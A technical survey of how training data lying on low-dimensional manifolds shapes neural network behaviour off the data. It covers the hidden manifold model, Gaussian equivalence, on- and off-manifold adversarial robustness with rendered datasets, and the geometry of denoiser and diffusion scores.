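Training on clean data leaves a network's behavior off the data manifold partly undetermined, so two networks can agree on nearly every test point and still compute different functions. Comparing them away from the data reveals the difference without an adversarial attack. In *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2020) made this comparison with handwritten digits, then built a synthetic dataset, the hidden manifold model, that reproduces the result. In this model, the label depends only on a point's position along the manifold, whereas on concentric spheres it depends on the normal direction.

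### How the data are built

Each data point begins as k latent factors z = (z₁, …, z_k), which are independent standard Gaussian numbers. A fixed matrix F with k rows and d columns turns them into d numbers, u = zF/√k, and a function f then acts on each of these numbers separately:

x = f(zF/√k).

Without f, the data would fill a flat k-dimensional subspace called the latent span, the set of all linear combinations of the rows of F. The function f, which Goldt and colleagues call the folding function, bends this subspace. They usually draw the entries of F at random, scaled so that every u_i has variance 1. The construction is a single-layer generator network.

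A second, fixed network called the teacher computes the label. In the hidden manifold model, the teacher receives z, while the network being trained, the student, receives only x. Labels computed from z are called latent labels. For comparison, a teacher can also compute the label from x.

By the chain rule, increasing z_r changes x_i at the rate f′(u_i)F_ri/√k. The r-th tangent vector is therefore row r of F with each coordinate i multiplied by f′(u_i), up to the common factor 1/√k. These k vectors span the tangent space, and the projector is computed from them as for any generator. If f′ is never zero, the normal vectors are the vectors perpendicular to the latent span with each coordinate i divided by f′(u_i).

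For example, if k = 1, d = 2, F = (1, 2) and f = tanh, the data lie on the curve (tanh z, tanh 2z). At z = 0 the tangent vector is (1, 2), which points 63 degrees above the horizontal. At z = 1 it is (0.42, 0.14), and the angle is only 19 degrees, because tanh has nearly leveled off in the second coordinate.

Goldt and colleagues mostly used the sign function, which turns every u_i into 1 or −1, so the data are isolated corners of a d-dimensional cube. With k = 10 and d = 784, the latent factors can produce about 6 × 10²⁰ of the roughly 10²³⁶ corners. A small change in z usually doesn't change x, so there are no tangent vectors and no split into tangent and normal parts. A smooth f such as tanh allows an exact split, as does ReLU except where some u_i is zero.

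### Two networks trained from different starts

In the first version of the paper, from September 2019, Goldt and colleagues trained pairs of two-layer networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits, starting each network from different random weights. They measured how often the two networks disagreed, both on test images and on inputs made of 784 independent Gaussian numbers.

Two binary classifiers disagree on an input when exactly one of them is wrong. If each has an error rate of 5%, they can disagree on at most 10% of the test images, and they disagree on 9.5% if their errors are independent. The networks agreed on the test images about as well as their error rates allowed, but their disagreement on the Gaussian inputs grew with the number of hidden neurons.

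Goldt and colleagues obtained the same behavior from synthetic data with k = 10, the sign function and latent labels. The students agreed on new inputs from the model but disagreed on half of the Gaussian inputs, which is chance level. When a teacher acting on x supplied the labels instead, both students recovered the teacher and agreed everywhere. Students with ReLU neurons behaved the same way, with the sign function still folding the data.

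| Training inputs | Labels | Two trained networks on Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | teacher acting on x | agree |
| Folded | teacher acting on x | agree |
| Folded | latent | disagree on half |
| Flat, f(u) = u | teacher acting on x | disagree on half |

### Why the inputs and the labels both matter

When the training inputs are Gaussian, the Gaussian probes are ordinary test points, so two accurate networks must agree on them. This holds even for a realistic task. When Goldt and colleagues used a network trained on handwritten digits as the teacher for Gaussian inputs, the disagreement did not appear. Accurate networks can disagree on the probes only if the training inputs leave out most of the input space.

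Folded inputs alone are not enough either. A teacher acting on x is a two-layer network of the same form as the student, so a student with enough hidden neurons can copy it exactly. To do so on the folded data, the student has to match the teacher's weights in every direction, and it therefore also matches the teacher's output on inputs that never occur in the data.

With latent labels, the student has no such network to copy. It has to estimate certain combinations of the k latent factors from d coordinates, and many weight vectors do this almost equally well. Their outputs are similar on the data but can differ greatly elsewhere.

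Folded inputs alone are enough to reproduce another difference between realistic and Gaussian data. In the 2020 version, Goldt and colleagues trained 100 two-layer networks for one pass through the data, each from a different starting point, and counted how often the networks classified each training example correctly. Some CIFAR-10 photographs were consistently easy to classify and others consistently hard. The same was true of folded inputs, whether the teacher acted on z or on x, but not of Gaussian inputs. A dataset can therefore resemble photographs in this respect without leaving students free to disagree off the manifold.

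### What bending adds

In the flat case, f(u) = u, the data lie on a linear subspace, and training does not change the weight components perpendicular to it, as Melamed and colleagues found for gradient descent. Goldt and colleagues observed disagreement on half of the Gaussian inputs even when the teacher acted on x. The teacher's weight components perpendicular to the subspace do not affect its outputs on flat data, so its labels contain no information about them.

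The disagreement is easy to estimate for linear classifiers. Suppose k = 10, d = 784, and the starting weights are about as large as the teacher's. After training, two students share the part of the weight vector inside the latent span, which makes up 10/784, or 1.3%, of its squared length. The rest is random and independent, so the two classifiers disagree on 49.6% of Gaussian inputs. Much smaller starting weights would remove most of this disagreement.

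Bending changes the result because training can change the weights in every direction the inputs span, and the bent data span more than k dimensions. In the two-dimensional example, the flat data lie on a line, so training cannot change the weights in the direction perpendicular to it. The tanh curve also has intrinsic dimension 1, but it spans the plane, so training can change the weights in every direction.

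The number of directions that become trainable depends on f as well as on k. If f(u) combines only u and u³, every coordinate of x is a sum of linear and cubic terms in the latent factors. With k = 10, there are 10 linear and 220 cubic terms, so the data span at most 230 dimensions. In a 784-dimensional space, at least 554 directions stay frozen despite the curvature. Non-polynomial functions, such as tanh and sign, generally have no such limit.

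### The Gaussian equivalence formula

Bending makes the perpendicular weights matter on the data, and Goldt and colleagues found a formula for how much. Let λ_i = w_i·x/√d be the input to hidden neuron i. The folding function enters the formula through three averages over a standard Gaussian number u:

a = the average of f(u), b = the average of u·f(u), c = the average of f(u)².

The Gaussian equivalence property applies when d and k grow large in a fixed ratio while the number of hidden neurons stays fixed. It also requires that the weights do not align too closely with the rows of F. The inputs to the student's hidden neurons, together with those to the teacher's, then follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The covariance between the inputs to neurons i and j is

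Q_ij = (c − a² − b²)·W_ij + b²·Σ_ij.

W_ij = w_i·w_j/d is the overlap of the complete weight vectors. Σ_ij is their overlap after projection onto the latent factors. It is the average of S_ir·S_jr over the k rows F_r of F, where S_ir = w_i·F_r/√d.

The formula treats each coordinate of x as if it were a + b·u_i plus independent noise of variance c − a² − b². There is no actual noise, because z determines x exactly, but the nonlinear part of f spreads the signal over so many directions that a small number of neurons cannot distinguish it from noise.

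| Folding function f(u) | a | b² | c − a² − b² | Share of variance that acts as noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| tanh u | 0 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 7% |
| max(0, u) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 27% |
| sign u | 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 36% |

A weight component q perpendicular to the latent span is perpendicular to every row of F, so it adds nothing to Σ, but it adds ‖q‖²/d to W. On flat data, the factor in front of W is zero, so q has no effect (the frozen case). On folded data, q changes the neuron's input by a random-looking amount with variance (c − a² − b²)·‖q‖²/d.

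When the teacher acts on x, the student must also reproduce this random-looking amount, because the teacher has such components too. It only disturbs the estimate of the latent factors when the labels are latent, so the best value of q is then zero. A student that fully converged to the best solution would therefore have no leftover perpendicular weights, and the formula alone does not predict chance-level disagreement. The disagreement has to come from how training approaches that solution.

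The formula suggests why small leftovers can persist and matter so much. For the sign function with k = 100 and d = 10,000, the data have a variance of about 64 in each of the 100 latent directions and 0.36 in each of the others. With a squared loss, a linear model therefore learns about 180 times more slowly in the other directions. The useful part of the weight vector can also be short, because the data vary so strongly along the latent directions. That part contributes only k/d, or 1%, as much to W as it does to Σ.

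Training also keeps producing perpendicular weights. Each step of stochastic gradient descent changes the weights by a multiple of x proportional to the current error, and x always has a scattered part. With latent labels, the error never quite vanishes because no student of this form can remove all the effective noise. In simulations by Goldt and colleagues, the final test error rose with k/d.

Two linear classifiers show the effect of these leftovers. Suppose that they share the same weights in the latent span and have independent perpendicular parts of equal length. For the dimensions above, the Gaussian approximation gives the following disagreement:

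| Length of the perpendicular part, relative to the shared part | Disagreement on the data | Disagreement on Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% | 13% |
| 1 | 3% | 33% |
| 3 | 10% | 47% |

Gaussian inputs vary equally in all directions, so the perpendicular weights affect the output far more on these inputs than on the data. Two classifiers can agree on 90% of the data while their agreement on Gaussian inputs is close to chance.

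Goldt and colleagues used the formula to derive equations that describe the network throughout training when each example is used only once. With d = 10,000, k = 100 and two hidden neurons, the equations closely matched a single simulated run. They derived the equivalence by checking averages of products of up to four neuron inputs and left a formal proof for later. *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (2020) established rigorous conditions for the equivalence with single-layer generators and tested the theory on pre-trained deep generators.

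### What the formula leaves open about normal slopes

The comparison on Gaussian inputs tests the networks far from the data. For the sign function, data points and Gaussian inputs both have a length of about √d, and the distance between a random pair is about 1.4 times that length. A difference between the networks' outputs that far away does not show how steep either network is at a data point. Two networks could have small normal derivatives at the data and still diverge farther out, while two with the same large normal derivatives would agree.

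The learning curves do not determine the local slopes either. Goldt and colleagues pointed out that any two folding functions with the same a, b and c give the same curves. For example, f(u) = 0.06u + 0.246u³ has almost exactly the same three values as the sign function, so the training equations are almost the same for both. But f is smooth and always increasing, so its data have a tangent space at every point, while the sign function's data have none.

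The missing quantity is the average of f′(u)². Suppose that a student's input gradient lies entirely in the latent span, and that k is large but much smaller than d. The tangent share of a typical gradient of this kind is then close to

b² / (average of f′(u)²).

It is 100% for flat data, 79% for tanh and 37% for the cubic function above, all far above the random baseline of 1% for k = 100 and d = 10,000. However, a student with no weights outside the latent span still has a substantial normal slope on a strongly folded surface, because the tangent space changes from point to point while the latent span stays fixed. Directions perpendicular to the latent span are the same as directions normal to the manifold only when f is linear.

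The theory also assumes a small, fixed number of hidden neurons, whereas the disagreement on handwritten digits grew with width. It lets k grow with d, while the main synthetic experiment used k = 10. The theory explains how weakly the data constrain the perpendicular weights, but it does not cover the conditions where the disagreement was largest.

### Robustness in models of this form

If the folding function is smooth, F and u determine the tangent space exactly, so the model would suit the question about curved manifolds that Melamed and colleagues left open. No published work appears to have measured the normal gradients of trained two-layer networks in this model, and the closest results concern simpler classifiers.

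Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, analyzed data built in the same way, with labels tied to the latent factors. They studied the boundary risk, which is the probability that a classifier labels a point correctly but changes its answer within a distance ε. For flat data and a linear classifier, they proved that the boundary risk vanishes in high dimensions if

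ε / (s·√(tangent share))

tends to zero. Here s is the smallest factor by which the map from latent factors to inputs stretches a vector. Their theorem states the condition through the share of the weights perpendicular to the latent span, which is one minus the tangent share.

In their main example, s is √(d/k). A classifier with all its weights in the latent span becomes robust as d/k grows. A classifier with randomly directed weights has a tangent share of about k/d, which cancels the gain and leaves the ratio at ε. Javanmard and Mehrabi gave an example of this failure in which the classifier uses only one input coordinate and its boundary risk stays above a positive constant however large d becomes.

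They also proved that the boundary risk of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error rate, vanishes when s grows fast enough. The result applies to the formula they chose for this classifier. On flat data, that formula has no weights perpendicular to the latent span. A version with such weights would be just as accurate but could be far less robust.

Adversarial training selects the robust version without being given the latent span. For a linear classifier with weights θ, the worst perturbation of length ε reduces the margin on every example by ε‖θ‖. This penalizes the norm of θ, so the best θ has no component perpendicular to the latent span. The proof covers flat data, but in simulations with d = 100 and 300 training examples, Javanmard and Mehrabi found the same decline in boundary risk for several folding functions, including tanh.

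In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) call an attack consistent if it leaves the score that determines the true label unchanged. When that score is linear in the inputs, a consistent attack of length ε exists at x exactly when ε‖w_⊥‖ ≥ |w·x|, where w is the classifier's weight vector and w_⊥ is its component perpendicular to the true weights.

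This split differs from the split into tangent and normal directions, because a consistent attack can move along the manifold as long as it keeps the true score constant. Vilucchio and colleagues extended their analysis to inputs that are features of latent variables, and found that adding parameters can raise or lower vulnerability, depending on the measure and the regime.

*The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (2022) proves a Gaussian equivalence for adversarially trained random feature models. The attacker changes the vector that enters the random feature map. That vector corresponds to z in the hidden manifold model, so the attack moves along the manifold and gives no information about normal directions.

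In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Diffusion under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Achilli, Ambrogioni and colleagues (2025) used the hidden manifold model to study diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. They assumed an idealized denoiser computed directly from the training points and found that a low intrinsic dimension greatly reduces the number of examples needed to avoid memorization, for both tanh and flat data.

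In *Asymptotic Learning Curves for Diffusion Models with Random Features Score*, George and Macris (2026) instead analyzed a denoising network with random first-layer weights and a trained second layer. On flat data, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grew in proportion to the intrinsic dimension. A folding function with only 5% of its variance in the nonlinear part weakened the benefit of a low intrinsic dimension. They attributed this to the effective noise in the Gaussian equivalence formula, which changes the data from a flat subspace to a Gaussian cloud filling the whole input space as the nonlinear share of the variance rises from zero to one.

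## Rendered images with a few known factors

A renderer is a program that draws a picture from a description. Like the hidden manifold model, it generates each data point from a few latent factors, but its data points are images that a person can recognize, while the model's are lists of numbers that don't depict anything. The factors may be the position, size and rotation of a letter, or the camera and lights around a three-dimensional object. The label usually names the letter or object and stays the same while these factors vary.

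### Settings, images and tangent directions

dSprites is a standard dataset of 64 by 64 pixel images, each showing a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background. The three shapes appear in every combination of 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions, which gives 737,280 images. Shape is a discrete choice, so the intrinsic dimension is 4, one for each of the other factors. The ambient dimension is 4,096 and the codimension is 4,092, so a random direction has a tangent share of only 0.1%.

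3D Shapes contains 480,000 color images of an object in a simple room. The images are also 64 by 64 pixels, but each pixel has three color values, so the ambient dimension is 12,288. The six factors are floor color, wall color, object color, object size, object shape and viewing angle. Researchers built both datasets to test whether networks can recover the factors from the images, not to study robustness.

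A differentiable renderer can compute the derivative of the image with respect to each continuous factor, and these derivatives are the tangent vectors. With any other renderer, one can approximate them by subtracting images rendered with slightly different settings. This takes two extra images per factor, or eight per point for the four continuous factors in dSprites. The stored dSprites images are too far apart to use. Neighboring rotations differ by about 9 degrees, which moves an edge 10 pixels from the center by about 1.6 pixels, so one has to render new images with smaller steps.

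The number of settings can exceed the intrinsic dimension. Programs often describe a camera by ten numbers: three for its position, three for the point it faces, three for the "up" direction and one for the field of view. Moving the target point along the line of sight leaves the image unchanged, and the three "up" numbers affect only how far the camera tilts sideways. That leaves seven independent ways to change the image. The tangent projector formula needs independent tangent vectors, so one has to remove the redundant settings first.

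### A moving edge

Whether these tangent vectors are exact depends on how the renderer draws edges. For example, suppose a one-dimensional image is white (1) to the left of position θ and black (0) to the right. Moving the edge by h changes the image only on a strip of width h, so the squared distance between the old and new images is h, and the distance is √h.

On a smooth manifold, the distance would shrink in proportion to h, and the distance divided by h would approach the length of the tangent vector. Here the ratio is 1/√h, which grows without limit as h shrinks. The direction doesn't converge either, because two consecutive steps change separate strips and are therefore perpendicular, however small they are. So this one-factor family of images has no tangent direction at any point.

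*Perturbation of the Eigenvectors of the Graph Laplacian* (2012) reports that Grimes and Donoho reached the same conclusion for a black object moving across a white background. *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds* (2011) gives the same rate for images with sharp edges, with the distance between two images at least proportional to the square root of the difference between their settings.

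Whether finite differences work on rendered images depends on how the renderer fills each pixel. In the original dSprites images, every pixel is either black or white. Moving a shape's edge slightly usually changes no pixels, but occasionally flips one. A finite difference with step h is 0 at a pixel that doesn't change and 1/(2h) at one that flips, so making h smaller does not improve the estimate.

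Anti-aliasing gives partly covered pixels an intermediate value, in the simplest case the fraction of the pixel that is white. Moving the edge within a pixel then changes only that pixel's value, at a constant rate, so the tangent vector points along that pixel's axis. When the edge enters the next pixel, the tangent vector jumps 90 degrees to the next pixel's axis. In two dimensions, an upright square has the same problem because a whole side enters a new column of pixels at once. The sides of a tilted square cross pixel boundaries gradually, so its tangent vectors turn without jumping.

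The step size also affects the estimated tangent direction. If the edge is in the middle of a pixel, a finite difference with a step of less than half a pixel gives the correct direction. With a step of one pixel, the estimate mixes three pixels in the proportions 1:2:1 and is off by 35 degrees. If a network's input gradient falls entirely on the middle pixel, its tangent share is 100% with the small step but 67% with the large one. If the gradient falls entirely on one of the neighboring pixels, the share rises from 0% to 17%.

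Blur removes the jumps. If a Gaussian blur softens the edge, the tangent vector becomes a smooth bump centered on the edge and turns gradually as the edge moves:

| Standard deviation of the blur, in pixels | Turn of the tangent vector when the edge moves by one pixel |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68° |
| 1 | 39° |
| 3 | 13° |
| 10 | 4° |

In 2005 Wakin and colleagues proposed smoothing the images with Gaussian filters of several widths, which gives tangent vectors at several scales. *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds* argues that defining a tangent as the limit of this smoothing is complicated, and impossible when only samples of the images are available. *Perturbation of the Eigenvectors of the Graph Laplacian* avoids the problem by assuming that the camera has already blurred the image.

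A tangent space can be exact for a particular renderer with fixed anti-aliasing and blur. If a network trains on sharp images but the tangent vectors come from blurred ones, splitting the network's response into on-manifold and off-manifold parts will assign some of it to the wrong part.

### Measuring the shape of image manifolds

Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, built image families dense enough to measure their geometry. They re-rendered dSprites at the same resolution, with better anti-aliasing and on a regular grid of settings. They also scaled and rotated the images in COIL-20, a collection of photographs of 20 objects on a turntable, which gave the dataset three factors.

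Finite differences between neighboring grid images give the matrix D of tangent vectors. Koulakis and Seibold used these derivatives to estimate three properties of each manifold:

- Volume is the manifold's k-dimensional size, such as length for one factor or area for two. It is the sum of √det(DᵀD) over the grid, multiplied by the size of a grid cell.
- Scalar curvature measures how the geometry inside the manifold differs from that of flat space.
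- Reach is the largest distance from the manifold within which every point has a single closest point on the manifold. For a circle, it is the radius.

If a step normal to the manifold is shorter than the reach, the starting point is still the closest point on the manifold, so the length of the step equals the distance from the manifold. After a longer step, another part of the manifold may be closer.

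For sufficiently smooth manifolds, the errors in the volume and curvature estimates shrink in proportion to the square of the grid spacing. The reach estimate converges more slowly because reach depends on the worst pair of points. On spheres, a hyperboloid and a torus, whose curvature is known, the grid-based curvature estimates were substantially more accurate than those of a method for scattered points, even when Koulakis and Seibold chose that method's best radius for each point with hindsight. The image families have no known values to compare against, so they checked whether the estimates converged as the grid became finer.

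This check needs care with the moving edge. The error estimates assume that the images have three continuous derivatives for volume and five for curvature, but a simple anti-aliased edge lacks even a first derivative at pixel boundaries. When the grid steps are much smaller than a pixel, the differences increasingly reflect the pixel boundaries instead of the object's movement. Koulakis and Seibold warn about these artifacts and recommend increasing the image resolution along with the grid density, or smoothing the matrix DᵀD.

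They then tested theorems about how quickly a fitted manifold approaches the true one as the number of examples n grows. They measured the error as the largest distance from a test point on the true manifold to the fitted one. Ignoring logarithms, a theorem by Genovese and colleagues gives an error of order n^(−2/(2+k)), and one by Fefferman and colleagues gives n^(−1/k). With four factors (k = 4), halving the error takes 8 times as many examples at the first rate and 16 times as many at the second.

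The measured errors fell at a rate closer to that of the second bound. Koulakis and Seibold chose the constants in both bounds to fit the measured errors, so the experiment tests only the rates. The result also depends on the fitting method, which approximated each small neighborhood by a flat surface. Earlier theory predicts an exponent of about 1/k for flat fits and 2/k for quadratic ones. The error fell at about the flat-fit rate or more slowly for a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with a stronger penalty on its latent code.

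Koulakis and Seibold also tracked the manifolds through the layers of a β-VAE. In deeper layers, curvature increased and reach decreased. They interpreted this as the manifolds becoming more intricate and approaching self-intersection. The average distance between the manifolds of different classes increased in layers closer to the latent code.

The paper does not measure the sensitivity of classifiers, which it leaves to future work. Its method is limited to four or five factors because the grid grows quickly with each added factor. With 40 values per factor, four factors require 2.6 million images and six require 4.1 billion. Calculating a classifier's tangent share would take far fewer images, only two per factor around each test point.

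### Letters with six known factors

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, studied classifiers on rendered letters. Their dataset, FONTS, contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. They rendered each letter in each typeface with 112 random transformations:

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical shift | −0.2 to 0.2 each |
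| Two shears | −0.5 to 0.5 each |
| Scale | 0.75 to 1.15 |
| Rotation | −90° to 90° |

The dataset has 1.12 million images of 28 by 28 pixels. Stutz and colleagues set aside 960,000 for training and 160,000 for testing, of which they used 40,000. The six factors give a codimension of 778 and a random tangent share of 0.8%. Letter and typeface are discrete choices, so the data manifold consists of 10,000 six-dimensional pieces, one for each letter in each typeface.

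A spatial transformer, a network component that resamples an image after a geometric transformation, applies the six factors. It is differentiable, so an attack can follow the gradient of the classifier's loss back to the factors. The renderer determines exactly which images belong to the manifold, but the derivatives that give the tangent vectors can jump when a sampling position crosses a pixel boundary, because spatial transformers normally interpolate linearly between pixels. Also, for an upright letter without shear, a tiny rotation has the same effect as two opposite shears, so the six derivative images span at most five dimensions.

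An on-manifold attack starts from the latent factors z of a test image and searches for a change ζ that maximizes the classifier's loss on the new image G(z + ζ). No entry of ζ may exceed 0.3 in absolute value. The letter and typeface stay fixed, so the correct label does not change. An ordinary attack changes the pixels directly, without regard to the manifold.

Stutz and colleagues found errors with on-manifold attacks, but much less easily than with ordinary attacks. The successful on-manifold changes looked like slight transformations of the letter, while ordinary perturbations looked like noise.

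To measure how far ordinary adversarial examples were from the manifold, Stutz and colleagues used 100 steps of Adam to search for the latent factors that produced the most similar image. The result was almost always the original test image, so the distance to the manifold was about the full length of the perturbation. They concluded that these examples leave the manifold almost at a right angle. They obtained similar results for handwritten characters and for clothing, where they approximated the manifold with a flat surface through 50 nearest neighbors.

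A random perturbation would give nearly the same distance. With 6 tangent directions out of 784, the normal part of a typical random perturbation is 99.6% as long as the whole perturbation. Even if the tangent part made up 10% of the squared length, 13 times the random baseline, the normal part would be 95% as long as the whole. So the experiment shows that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but not that adversarial perturbations lie more in normal directions than random ones do.

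Stutz and colleagues also argued theoretically that if the loss is constant on the manifold near a data point, its gradient has no tangent part, so the direction that increases the loss fastest is normal to the manifold. They justify the assumption by the low training and test loss of a good classifier, but a low loss is not enough. With two classes and the logistic loss, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the network's output multiplied by a number that shrinks as the loss falls. This reduces the tangent and normal parts by the same factor, so the tangent share stays the same. The argument works only if the network's output is nearly constant along the manifold.

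*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) compared ordinary and on-manifold attacks on another controlled visual task, with training that approximated unlimited data. Errors on ordinary test images tended to be near the true boundary between the classes, while adversarial examples existed almost everywhere. Restricting attacks to the manifold reduced adversarial errors by 90%, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. The 90% reduction suggests that most adversarial errors depended on leaving the manifold, but the restriction also gives the attack fewer directions to search. Restricting attacks to the same number of random directions would show how much of the reduction comes from the smaller search.

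### Adversarial training on and off the manifold

Stutz and colleagues varied the number of training images and measured test error and the success rates of both kinds of attack. With more training images, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together. They concluded that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalization, because an on-manifold adversarial example is an image that could have appeared in the test set. On spheres with hundreds of intrinsic dimensions, almost every point can be close to an error even when the test error is too small to measure, but this can happen only to a much lesser extent with six factors.

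For a given training method, the success rate of ordinary attacks barely depended on test error. For fully connected networks with four hidden layers, it stayed close to 100% whatever the test error, except after ordinary adversarial training. This is consistent with the idea that clean data doesn't constrain how a network responds in directions normal to the data manifold.

On-manifold adversarial training attacks the latent factors of the training images and trains the network on the resulting letters. On FONTS, this substantially reduced test error, especially with few training images. It brought no corresponding gain in robustness to ordinary attacks, which is what one would expect if all the added images lie on the manifold.

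Ordinary adversarial training made the networks more robust to pixel changes but increased test error. Stutz and colleagues attributed the increase to the network having to learn noise patterns as well as the letters. With about 1.5 to 2 times as much training data, a residual network trained this way matched the accuracy of normal training. Combining the two kinds of adversarial training lowered test error but also reduced robustness somewhat.

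When no renderer is available, on-manifold training needs a learned generator. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class. On FONTS, they could compare the results with those from the true renderer, and the learned generators were good enough to preserve the benefit of on-manifold training. The benefit was smaller but still significant on handwritten characters, and smaller again on clothing. Training against shifts, rotations and other transformations chosen by an attack restored the benefit on both of these datasets.

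A single generator for all classes was less useful, even when the attack could change each latent factor by at most 0.1. An attack could turn one letter into another while the training label stayed the same, and test error was slightly higher than with normal training.

The same concern about labels applies to Tsipras and colleagues' argument that no classifier can be both accurate and robust on a certain toy dataset. Stutz (2022) objected in a doctoral thesis that the perturbation in their example makes the other label more probable, so a classifier should change its prediction. In the terms used for parallel planes and spheres, the attack moves the input in a direction that carries information about the label.

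### Searching camera and light settings

A renderer also lets researchers look for tangent failures in images of three-dimensional objects. *Differentiable Rendering* (2020) reviews attacks that change an object's shape, lighting or pose. Some use poses that are rare in ordinary images, so they test the network outside its training range.

In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) searched only within that range. They rendered about half a million images of objects from 11 categories, using 40 3D models per category. All objects had the same plain material and background. They drew the ten numbers describing the camera and the eleven describing each of the one to four lights at random from fixed distributions.

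CMA-Search looks for classification errors without using gradients. It starts with a correctly classified image, renders variants with slightly different settings, moves the search towards the variants that came closest to causing an error, and repeats. For ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, changing the camera settings led to an error from 71% of the starting images, with an average change of 1.83% of the settings' range. Changing the light settings led to an error from 42%, with an average change of 6.52%.

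| Network | Accuracy on random views | Camera search succeeds | Light search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased convolutional network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Shift-invariant convolutional network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 58% | 85% | 65% |

These errors cannot result from leaving the manifold, because the renderer could have produced every altered image for the training set. But they are weaker evidence of a hidden flaw than the errors on concentric spheres, because ResNet-18 misclassifies a quarter of random views, and a search through nearby views will often find a misclassified one. In the table, camera searches succeeded less often against more accurate networks, which fits the link Stutz and colleagues found between test error and on-manifold robustness. A small change in the settings can also change the pixels a lot, since moving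 the camera can shift every edge in the picture.

Madan and colleagues attributed the errors to data points lying close to the true boundaries between classes. In simpler data, where each class filled a high-dimensional box, they found that the errors clustered near the boundary, which supports this explanation. They could not repeat that test on the rendered objects because the boundary between two object categories is hard to define.

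Adding adversarial examples to the training set did not help on the simpler data. In 100 dimensions, Madan and colleagues added 20,000 of them to 100,000 training points, and the search still found adversarial examples from every starting point. Stutz and colleagues' on-manifold training worked better, but it had to cover only six factors and generated new adversarial examples throughout training.

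The number of factors also affects how hard it is to find errors. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018) adjusted 147 coefficients to find lighting that caused errors. When the lighting had to match a natural sky described by only three numbers, errors still existed but were harder to find.

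## Denoisers, diffusion models and distance predictors: training that includes points off the manifold

Training on clean data alone doesn't constrain a classifier's slopes in normal directions that contain no data, so those slopes depend on other factors, such as the starting weights. Some training methods move each example off the manifold and supply the correct output for the displaced point. Denoisers and diffusion models displace examples with random noise, while Distance Learner displaces them by known distances. The loss then constrains the slopes in normal directions, but the correct slope depends on what the network is trained to output.

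### The score of noisy data

A diffusion model turns noise into data using the score, the gradient of the log density of noisy data. At each point, the score gives the direction in which this log density rises fastest.

Suppose that the clean points x₀ lie on a k-dimensional linear subspace of d-dimensional space. Let A be a matrix whose k perpendicular unit columns span the subspace, so that AAᵀ is the tangent projector. Adding Gaussian noise with variance h to every coordinate gives a noisy point x. The density at x is proportional to the average of exp(−‖x − x₀‖²/2h) over all clean points x₀. By Pythagoras's theorem,

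‖x − x₀‖² = ‖AAᵀx − x₀‖² + ‖(I − AAᵀ)x‖².

The second term is the same for every x₀, so it comes out of the average:

log p(x) = −‖(I − AAᵀ)x‖²/(2h) + a function of AAᵀx.

The normal part of the gradient is therefore

−(1/h)(I − AAᵀ)x.

When data lie in a linear subspace, the score of the noised data splits into a part along the subspace and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part points straight back to the subspace and does not depend on how the data are distributed within it. Many diffusion models also shrink the clean data slightly before adding noise, but the shrunken points stay in the subspace, so the formula for the perpendicular part does not change. *Score Approximation, Estimation and Distribution Recovery of Diffusion Models on Low-Dimensional Data* (2023) used this decomposition to study how diffusion models learn such data.

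With h = 0.01, the normal derivative of the score is −100. The matching denoiser is D(x) = x + h·score(x), which equals the average of the clean points that could have produced x. Its normal derivative is 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0. One can compute either function from the other.

| Network output | Correct output after a normal displacement n | Normal derivative at h = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | −n/h | −100 |
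| Estimate of the noise, in units of its standard deviation | n/√h | 10 |
| Denoised point | no change | 0 |
| Distance to the subspace | length of n | 1, moving away |

The tangent share differs just as much between the score and the denoiser. If the data are Gaussian with unit variance on a 5-dimensional subspace of 100-dimensional space, the tangent derivatives are −0.99 for the score and 0.99 for the denoiser. Over the whole Jacobian, the tangent share is 0.0005% for the score and 100% for the denoiser, compared with a random baseline of 5%. A correct score network must therefore have high off-manifold sensitivity, although this would be a fault in a classifier that should ignore directions in which the data do not vary.

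### Why noise fixes the normal slope

Training with noise in an empty normal direction makes zero the best slope for a denoiser there, as in the linear networks of Braun and colleagues. With h = 0.01, gradient descent removes a linear denoiser's leftover slope in that direction about 100 times more slowly than it learns a direction in which the data have unit variance.

For nonlinear denoisers, *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) shows that a small denoising error implies an approximately low-rank Jacobian. Such a denoiser responds strongly in only a few directions, which can vary from one noisy image to another.

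The ideal denoiser's Jacobian equals the covariance of the clean points that could have produced x, divided by h. When the clean data lie in a flat subspace, these points have no variance in normal directions, so the Jacobian is zero in those directions. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) notes that the identity holds only for the ideal denoiser. A covariance matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, but a trained denoiser's Jacobian has these properties only approximately.

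### The score near a curved manifold

On a curved manifold, the nearest point Π(x) replaces the flat projection. *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits the score into −(x − Π(x))/h and a second part that depends on the data distribution and the curvature. The split is valid within the manifold's reach, where the nearest point is unique. When the noise is large, many noisy points fall outside this region, and the paper instead writes the score as a weighted sum of contributions from flat approximations to different patches of the manifold.

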